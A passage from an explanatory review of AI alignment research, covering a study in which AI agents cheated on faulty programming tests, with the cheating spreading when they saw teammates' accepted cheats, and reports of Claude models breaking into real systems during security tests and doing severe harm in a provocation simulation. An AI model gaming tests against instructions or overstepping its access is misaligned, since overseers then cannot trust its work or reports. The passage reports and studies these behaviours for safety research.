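Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is to measure divergence from their earlier learner, which queries the demonstrator when it is uncertain. If that learner's guarantee holds, limiting divergence from it is at least as strict as limiting divergence from the person. But nobody knows how to build such a learner at the scale of a language model. It would also need people available to answer its queries, and keeping a system close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses human ability.

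### Agents that copy agents

Models can also pick up bad behaviour from their surroundings without any change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could pass the test by cheating, which the instructions forbade, or it could report the fault or submit correct code anyway.

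Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, and 94 per cent of those who saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw them still cheated.

The effect spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when these agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared. The cheating seems to depend on what is in the agent's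 context.

The agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84, so they didn't need a human example. The tendency to copy may still have a human origin, since research shows that people also break rules more readily after seeing others do so, and Vaid based his predictions on that research. Alternatively, the agents may have copied because the record gave them a method that worked, although every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

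Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and only 2 after a second. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary work.

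The findings also matter because developers now train new models on text from earlier ones. If that text contains successful cheating, a new model could learn to cheat by predicting it, just as it learns from text written by people.

### How current models behave

Unlike the other models in Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. If so, training can also make a model resist bad examples.

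Other evidence suggests that more reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models worse. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 by most measures of alignment. It took fewer reckless or destructive actions and was more honest when working as an agent. Marks and colleagues write that thinking of the Assistant as a human-like character remained just as useful for predicting its behaviour even as developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025.

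Serious failures still happen. During security tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real systems after a mistake left them connected to the internet. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity. In all four, the models kept to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight or pursue another goal.

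That is more like an employee who will do almost anything to finish a job than a schemer waiting for a chance to take over. Anthropic looked for the cause in training and found milder examples of the same self-serving reasoning, but these didn't become more common as reinforcement learning went on. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke such behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

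Good results on standard tests are weaker evidence than they appear. One of the researchers who trained Claude to cheat on 80 tasks said it was very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that anything was wrong with the model, even though it took part in every simulated attack the researchers tried.
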